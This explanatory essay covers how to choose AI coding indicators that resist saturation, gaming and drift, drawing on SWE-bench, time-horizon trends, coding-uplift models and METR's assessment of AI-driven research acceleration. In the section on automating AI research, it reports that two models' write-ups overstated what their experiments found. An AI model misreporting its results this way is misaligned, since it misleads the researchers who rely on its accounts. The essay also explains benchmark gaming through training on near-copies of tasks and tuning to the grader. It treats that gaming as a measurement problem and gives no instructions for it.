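# Choosing AI coding indicators that resist saturation, gaming and drift

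## What a coding indicator is and how it stops being informative

A coding indicator is a measurable quantity that forecasters use to track how well AI systems write software. The most common kind is the best score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a method for marking them. Another is sales of AI coding tools. These numbers matter mainly as evidence about a target outcome that is much harder to measure, such as when AI will do most of the work of software engineers, or what share of AI research it will take over. AI research gets particular attention because so much of it is programming, and because AI that did the research could speed up its own improvement. An indicator is worth using only while its value provides information about the target outcome.

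### Turning a vague question into one with an answer

Two people could agree about every future event and still give dates five years apart for when AI will automate software engineering. One might mean the year in which AI types nearly all new code, the other the year in which companies stop hiring engineers. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, recommends a test for such ambiguity that it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The test is to imagine giving the question to a clairvoyant. If someone who can see the whole future still can't say whether the event happened, the question is badly worded. The remedy is to ask several narrower questions that people can check.

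Even a well-defined indicator can be hard to verify. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warns that claims about some kinds of automation could be messy and slow to resolve, and even slower for outsiders if companies keep their most powerful systems internal. Much of the appeal of a benchmark score is that it avoids most of these problems.

A question that somebody can decide has four parts:

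- a quantity, including the conditions under which someone measures it;
- a threshold, the value that counts as "yes";
- a date;
- a source, the place where everyone agrees to look up the answer.

A yes-or-no forecasting question fixes both the threshold and the date. Other questions leave one of the two for the forecaster to estimate. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* sets the date at the end of 2025, and forecasters estimate the top score on this benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) sets the score, and forecasters estimate the date.

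The quantity usually has to be defined more carefully than it seems. The end-of-2025 question came from a survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* by Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), who counted only scores from a single attempt at each task. They therefore excluded a score of 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, which they took to be the best of five attempts. They reasoned that an engineer at work can't see the tests that will mark the job, so can't pick the best of five tries. The source can fail too. The same survey included a question about the risk level that OpenAI would assign to its models for persuasion, which became unanswerable when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework.

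### How a repository-level task works

Many coding indicators use the type of task that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. These tasks are built from material on GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code and its history in repositories. A user who finds a bug files a report, called an issue. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

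Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each human fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks where the code installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue complains that a login function queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username, which is a waste. The human fix adds two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. A model that attempts this task receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood just before the fix. It doesn't receive the fix or the tests. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove.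 Marking then runs automatically:

1. The marking program restores the old version of the code and installs it.
2. It adds the tests that came with the human fix.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch won't apply even after an automatic repair, the model scores zero on the task.
4. It runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests worked all along, and they check that the patch has broken nothing else.
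5. The model passes the task only if every test in both groups passes.

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an older feature scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks passed. In the median task, the codebase has about 400,000 lines, the human fix changes about 15 of them, and there are one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Most of the tests therefore check whether the patch broke anything, and often only one checks whether it solved the problem.

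SWE-bench Verified is a subset of these tasks. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 with clear descriptions and tests that looked fair.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues pasted a selection of files into the prompt and asked the model for a patch. Models now usually work as agents that run commands, read files, try out changes and submit when they are done. The software that lets them do this is called a scaffold, and a score depends on both the model and its scaffold. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a Claude model whose score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. For this reason, SWE-bench also publishes a comparison in which every model gets the same minimal scaffold, a simple loop with a command line.

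### Saturation, gaming and drift

Suppose a benchmark called FixScore has 400 tasks of this kind. A forecaster wants to know what share of maintenance requests at software companies AI will handle without an engineer. So far, AI has handled 10% of requests this way when the best FixScore result was 30%, 15% when it was 45%, and 20% when it was 60%. The forecaster therefore estimates the share by dividing the best score by three. This rule can fail in three different ways, and each case below starts with a best score of 60%.

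**Saturation** is when an indicator can no longer tell the best systems apart, usually because their scores are near the highest reachable value. Suppose the five best models score between 91% and 93% on a test of about 400 tasks. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* tasks is roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*). The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 1.9 percentage points here. A gap has to exceed about twice that, or 3.8 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. First and fifth place are only 2 points apart, so the test can't reliably rank these models.

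One of these models might handle 35% of requests at real companies and another 50%, but the rule gives 31% for both. Even a perfect score would give only 33%, so the forecast will be too low from here on, and the error will grow as the models improve. Whether the best score will pass 95% by some date now depends on eight particular tasks, some of which may have faulty tests.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. FixScore would be stagnant if the top five models all scored 40%, which is a reason to wait, because a new kind of model may well spread the scores out again. To measure the first condition, they divide the gap between first and fifth place by its standard error to get *R*,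 then compute exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the top models become harder to tell apart. FixScore would get 0.95, "very high" on their scale. But this depends on their choice to count a benchmark of *n* tasks as if it had only √*n*, which stops very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. With all 400 tasks counted, the same scores give 0.34, or "moderate". The index is probably better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding exactly when one has stopped being informative.

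**Gaming** means raising a score without improving the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose every developer now puts its FixScore at the top of its announcements. One developer trains its model on thousands of near-copies of the tasks and tunes the scaffold to the quirks of the marking program. Its score rises from 60% to 85%. The model still handles 20% of requests at the companies that use it, but the forecaster's rule now gives 28%, which is too high. The forecaster can't tell from the score alone that this rise isn't real progress.

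Economists and social scientists have known this pattern for decades as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the general effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the most direct version, which they call metric manipulation, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. In other versions, an incentive attached to the measure leads people to find other ways to raise it. People other than developers have incentives too. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that high stakes on a question can make it worthwhile to inflate the number it depends on, for instance with bots. Download counts for a coding tool seem more exposed to this than a benchmark score does.

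A benchmark can be gamed without bad intent, most clearly through contamination, which is the presence of its tasks or solutions in a model's training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where the training data contain the test item itself, from syntactic contamination, where they contain a reworded version. A developer that searches its data only for exact matches will miss the reworded items. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI compares the problem to students seeing the questions and answers before an exam. Even if they memorized nothing, they will do better than students who never saw them. Developers can't easily prevent contamination, because people copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets soon after release. According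 to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even tasks behind an access gate can enter a model's training data when it learns from another model's output.

**Drift** is a change over time in what a given value of an indicator implies about the target outcome. Suppose the best score is still 60%, with plenty of room above it, and nobody has trained on the tasks. But companies have spent a year giving AI their small, clear requests, often fixing the causes, so new requests are longer and vaguer. The same model handles 12% of them. If companies instead learn to write clearer requests and better tests, the model might handle 30%. The rule still gives 20% in both cases. The forecaster doesn't know which way to correct for drift, whereas saturation and gaming tend to push a forecast in a known direction.

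Manheim and Garrabrant describe a closely related problem they call a change in regime, where a relationship that held in the observed range stops holding outside it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for.

An indicator can also drift because the method of measurement changes. The research group Epoch AI runs its own tests of many models on SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI re-ran key models and started a new version of the series. Joining the old and new scores would have made the upgrade look like a jump in the models' ability.

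The three failures also differ in how hard they are to detect. Saturation is visible in the scores alone. Detecting gaming requires testing the same models on tasks they can't have seen. Drift is the hardest to detect, because it shows up only when someone measures the target outcome or something close to it, and the indicator was needed because that outcome is hard to measure.

### Easy to resolve, far from the target

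Indicators closer to what forecasters want to know tend to be harder to measure. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a similar trade-off in forecasting global catastrophes, where questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance and those of undisputed relevance can take decades to resolve. The waits are shorter in coding, but the trade-off is much the same. Anyone can read a benchmark score off a leaderboard in a minute. Measuring a merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that a project's maintainers would accept, takes up maintainers' time and depends on their judgment. Coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, is closer still to what forecasters want to know, but the figures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* range from 1.04 to 4. The closest of these indicators is the Automated Coder,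 a milestone from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. A leading AI company reaches it when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, a choice no company is going to test by experiment.

A program can grade a task only if the request is clear, the correct behavior is settled in advance and nobody needs to be consulted. Brand and Denain note that selecting for these properties favors small, isolated bugs, while engineers also design new features and work from vague requirements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The tasks are clean and give quick feedback, so a high score doesn't imply that AI can automate research.

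Forecasters therefore need a way to convert the indicator to the target, and this conversion usually depends much more on judgment than the indicator does. The AI Futures Project relies on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. The revision was reasonable, but it changed the meaning of the indicator threefold on the basis of one person's judgment.

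Karger and colleagues suggest using clusters of early indicators, each closely correlated with the outcome and only weakly correlated with the others. Forecasters of AI progress already ask about several kinds of quantity: AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. For coding there are four main designs to choose from:

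- Held-out and renewed task sets are benchmarks whose owners keep the tasks from model developers, or replace them regularly, so that developers can't train on the answers.
- A benchmark paired with a field measure, meaning one taken from real software work such as merged changes or time saved, lets a forecaster check whether a higher score shows up on the job.
- Revenue and adoption figures for coding tools track what customers pay for and use, and they have no top mark to run into.
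- A composite index turns many benchmark scores into one number, so that harder benchmarks can join as the old ones fill up.

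## Decide what the indicator should predict

The best of these designs depends on the target outcome, and forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what coding progress leads to. If better coding AI leads quickly to automated AI research, the most useful indicator is how much faster engineers at AI companies work. If organizations need many years to adapt, that speedup is weak evidence about the wider economy, and a forecaster should look at what ordinary firms do with the tools.

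### Where forecasters think coding leads

The AI Futures Project treats coding as the first stage on the way to automated research, reasoning that faster coding speeds up experiments, which produce better models, which code better still. At its Automated Coder milestone, AI can do the full range of coding work alone, though perhaps less efficiently than people on some tasks. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone after that is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

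People who share this picture can still disagree about dates. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. All three forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government pause that delayed the milestone wouldn't count against their forecasts.

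A forecaster can accept every benchmark trend and still expect a much longer wait for AI that can do whole jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued publicly that the wait will last decades. A crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how much they infer from benchmark scores about progress toward such AI. A year of scores does little to settle this disagreement. In a 2025 survey of 421 forecasters by Binksmith and colleagues, those who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

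Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. On this view, a software firm with a much better model still has to change how it reviews code and who answers for errors before its output rises much. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. This gap matters for the choice of indicator because nearly all coding benchmarks use tasks with verifiable answers.

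The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wider range of people. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

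The same people expected AI to master long coding tasks much sooner. Asked when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. For experts, that leaves 20 years between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do almost any desk job well. The strict definition of AGI explains part of the gap, but a gap this long suggests that the typical expert, like Erdil, thinks coding ability is a weak guide to AI's other abilities.

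The panel probably underestimated how fast the coding indicator would rise. The 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. How far this should move the 2050 date depends on the same disagreement. Lifland would presumably move it a lot and Erdil hardly at all.

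### Why time horizon wasn't enough

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, but by August it thought the method had two huge weaknesses.

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The answer also depends on which tasks are used to measure the horizon. Compared with METR's tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon about 20 times higher on tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times lower on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies.

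The second is that people disagree about how much the trend will bend upward. Suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes just over nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the wait is 37 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 25 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. These two curves are hard to distinguish with only a few years of data because they stay close together at first.

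The project therefore added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, which it calls anchors. The first uses a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmark scores. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster must then guess the developer's revenue when it reaches the milestone. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that a company uses to serve customers. The project expects revenue growth to slow from its past rate of ten times a year, and assumes five to seven times a year.

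The other new anchor is coding uplift, which the project weights most heavily. It thinks the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon, and it expects uplift growth to stay closer to exponential. Uplift also reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does, but it is hard to measure.

Uplift has also lagged far behind the project's own "AI 2027" scenario. The blog Second Thoughts highlighted an earlier assessment that put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but uplift at only 17% of its predicted value. The project later explained that this was partly because it had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. That explanation is fair, but it also shows how uncertain even past values of this indicator are.

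All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the methods share much of one underlying model and the same people chose the inputs for each. They concede that they may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs.

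### Working through the uplift model

The simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI contributes. If uplift is *U* today, the target is *T* and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*T* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows the results for other starting points, all with a target of 20x.

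| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives | Uplift in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 | 1.2x |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 | 2.1x |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 | 6.3x |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 | 33x |

The forecast depends less on the target than on the doubling time. The project's full model puts the Automated Coder at 32x in the median case, and Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because AI can still do some coding tasks at which it is less efficient than humans. Going back to 32x would add less than four months to the 21-month wait. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time of ten months would lengthen it from 21 months to 42. In the full model, the doubling time also shortens as AI gets close to automating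 all coding tasks.

Two of the three inputs rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. For the starting value, Kokotajlo weighed a survey average of 4x against much lower figures. One was a private estimate of 1.7x by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which covered AI research labor as a whole. Another came from a trial by METR (2026), which found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this result was too low because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

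The doubling time depends on the surveys even more. In September 2025, staff chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25x from Claude Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 4x. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend for Anthropic's models, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought the true doubling time was longer.

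Staff probably overestimate their uplift, as the project acknowledges, but this distorts the level more than the doubling time. If people always report three times the real gain, the true figures are 0.08 and 1, still a twelvefold rise. However, the first survey result is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

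Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the 4x figure because the survey was informal and heavy users were more likely to answer. An earlier METR study also found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR made similar criticisms of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, including of its sample size and question framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. The surveys would be a much more useful indicator if Anthropic asked the same people the same questions every few months.

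### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving directly, rather than through a measure of coding. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

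The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible explanations are that the index understated how fast Anthropic was improving before, and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

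METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. A faster rise in an index doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, which it attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

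Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

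Even the AECI trend depends on models that aren't available to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capability with Mythos and growth at the old pace otherwise. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend. A forecasting question about public models could therefore miss an acceleration that had already happened inside a company.

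If the question instead resolved on Anthropic's announcement that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy, the answer would depend partly on how Anthropic interprets that policy. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the reason. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it, but Anthropic said in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" it. Similarly, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a related early warning threshold.

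The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts a great deal in response. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This fits METR's numbers, since 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November. He had also given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now everyone who worked on the update thinks one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down by much, and METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the change.

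They also tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported labor uplift gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median moved to February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made it later. These dates are for automated research, a harder target than the Automated Coder, so they aren't directly comparable with the dates in the table above.

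Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but thinks, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), that people have drawn too much from them. One objection is that a company can find better methods faster because it has more computing power for experiments, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out. The other is that many people with long timelines expect progress to slow after AI research is automated, because AI will need data from other fields that it can't easily collect. METR measured how fast research at an AI company is going, so its estimate gives these people no reason to change their minds.

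### Does faster coding mean faster research?

Coding is only part of research, and researchers' labor is only part of what makes models better. A rise in coding output therefore produces a smaller percentage rise in research output, and an even smaller one in the rate of model progress.

In a July note, METR (2026) estimated the first step, from code output to researchers' total output, for an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Under the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economics formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results, researchers' total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Every model METR tried gave a factor of more than 2. These figures assume that AI helps only with code.

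The remaining steps come from Cotra. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power to test their ideas. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, algorithms improve faster by the square root of the labor gain, which here is √2.8, or about 1.7. Overall capability also depends on training compute. If algorithms and training compute each contributed half of past progress, and only algorithms now improve faster, overall progress speeds up by the average of 1.7 and 1, or about 1.3. On these assumptions, eight times as much code makes AI progress about 1.3 times as fast.

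The same calculation can be done backward from METR's estimate. To double the pace of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which would take nine times as much research labor. If AI helped only with code, code output would have to rise 81-fold. Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need a labor uplift of around 10x today, partly because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. These figures are very uncertain, but if they're roughly right, AI must be helping with much more than programming, and an indicator that measures only coding will miss a large part of the change.

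Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the agents' results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

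These tests are small, covering three research problems in total, and stronger models have appeared since. But they are still the most direct public evidence on the link from coding to research, and they suggest that AI is better at engineering than at choosing good ideas and judging results. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results that suggest otherwise. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments. However, the tasks had verifiable answers, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect AI to look strongest on tasks of that kind.

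This is all consistent with METR. An AI that can't come up with a good training method can still make a researcher much faster by building and running the researcher's experiments. But the Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without the human, and the November forecast requires AI to reach that point within about a year.

### What each view should watch

Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's account should watch coding uplift at AI companies, measured repeatedly by the same method. Kokotajlo's inputs imply an uplift of 6.3x by August 2027. A careful measurement near 2x then would be strong evidence against those inputs and would fit the slower case that starts from 1.2x. Whether coding uplift speeds up research needs a separate check. If uplift reached 10x but the ECI kept rising at its old rate, coding would have improved without the effect on research that makes it important in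 this account.

The better indicators for the November forecast of automated research in 2027 are a repeat of METR's assessment and new versions of the two research experiments that use problems the models can't have seen. If the best models late in 2027 still achieve only a small fraction of the human gain on such problems, the forecast is probably wrong, even if their coding scores are high. A return to the old rate of progress would also count against it, as would evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up only in line with its computing power for experiments.

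Benchmark scores barely test Erdil's position, because it is compatible with rapid gains in them. Field measures are more informative, especially the share of AI-written changes that maintainers accept and how much customers pay for the tools. If these kept rising in step with scores for several years, it would be hard to argue that benchmarks are weak proxies. Revenue is already some evidence against this view, because it grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. But customers will pay for AI that does valuable parts of a job, so revenue alone doesn't show that AI can do the whole job.

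Testing Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view requires evidence from ordinary organizations, such as how much more working software a firm produces per employee and how long after a model's release the gain appears. Even a 20x uplift at Anthropic wouldn't refute their view, because an AI company is unusually quick to reorganize around its own product. Large gains at banks and hospitals within months of a release, with little change in how they work, would count strongly against it.

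The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made two forecasts, one for 2030 and one for 2050. An eight-hour time horizon in 2027 would show that the 2030 date was too late, but it wouldn't be much evidence about the 2050 date. A better test of that date is whether AI outperforms strong professionals across whole occupations at a reasonable cost. If it did so in several non-physical occupations by the early 2030s, the 20-year gap between the forecasts would look much too long.

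## Check how long past coding indicators stayed informative

A test that won't produce a result until late 2027 or the early 2030s needs an indicator that still works by then. Few coding benchmarks have stayed informative for even two years. The table shows how long seven indicators that forecasters have used lasted.

| Indicator | Released | First leading value | Later leading value | When it stopped separating the best systems | Why |
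|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8% | 92% (June 2024) | By mid-2024 | Scores close to the maximum |
| Codeforces rating | First AI result in February 2022 | 1,238 | 3,455 (February 2026) | No clear date | No maximum, but few human rivals left and a weak link to engineering |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 80.9% (end of 2025) | February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it | Contamination and faulty tests |
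| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | July 2026, when OpenAI retracted its recommendation | Broken tasks |
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | 0.61 (end of 2024) | 1.13 (end of 2025) | Not shown | Room left at the end of 2025, but some leading models had no score |
| METR's 50% time horizon | March 2025 | 1 hour | About a working week (November 2026, new tasks) | February to May 2026, for the old tasks | Too few long tasks |
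| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | No release date | $6.4 billion (end of 2024) | $30.4 billion (end of 2025) | Hasn't | No maximum |

In HumanEval, a model writes 164 short Python functions from descriptions. OpenAI released it with a first score from a model called Codex. By the time Anthropic reported 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival would have needed about 97% to be clearly ahead, by the same standard-error calculation as for FixScore. HumanEval had therefore stayed informative for about three years, the longest of any benchmark in the table that has clearly stopped being informative.

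Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates entrants by whom they beat, as chess federations do. DeepMind estimated a rating of 1,238 for AlphaCode, and four years later Google reported 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Ratings have no upper limit, but they become less precise when few competitors of similar strength remain. AI developers also calculate their models' ratings themselves by simulating past contests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A larger limitation is that the contests consist of short puzzles with known answers. Once a model beats nearly every human at them, a further rise in its rating is weak evidence of how well it works in a large codebase.

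SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as a coding indicator. In the last six, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It concluded that many of the tests rejected correct solutions and that the leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. The best score was still nearly 20 points below 100%, so a forecaster who looked only at the leaderboard might have thought that the benchmark would stay useful for another year.

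OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% at first to 80.3% eight months later, or about seven points a month. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the five-month-old recommendation. Pro's low starting score therefore didn't keep it informative for long. A forecaster who chose Pro in February for a question about the end of 2026 would have lost the indicator before the question closed.

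An indicator with room for higher scores is still of little use if people stop running the best models on it, which is a risk with RE-Bench. METR built RE-Bench from seven machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, and scaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at about 1.8, the average of separate limits for the seven tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but on only five of the tasks, and nobody had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.

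The useful lives of these indicators fell from three years to 18 months and then to 10 months, but there are too few cases to establish a trend. The indicators also stopped being informative for different reasons, and watching for scores near 100% would have given timely warning only for HumanEval.

### How time horizon ran out of tasks

Time horizon can saturate, even though a task can always be longer, because METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. METR runs each model several times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human expert needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. To estimate this length well, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including some that the model fails.

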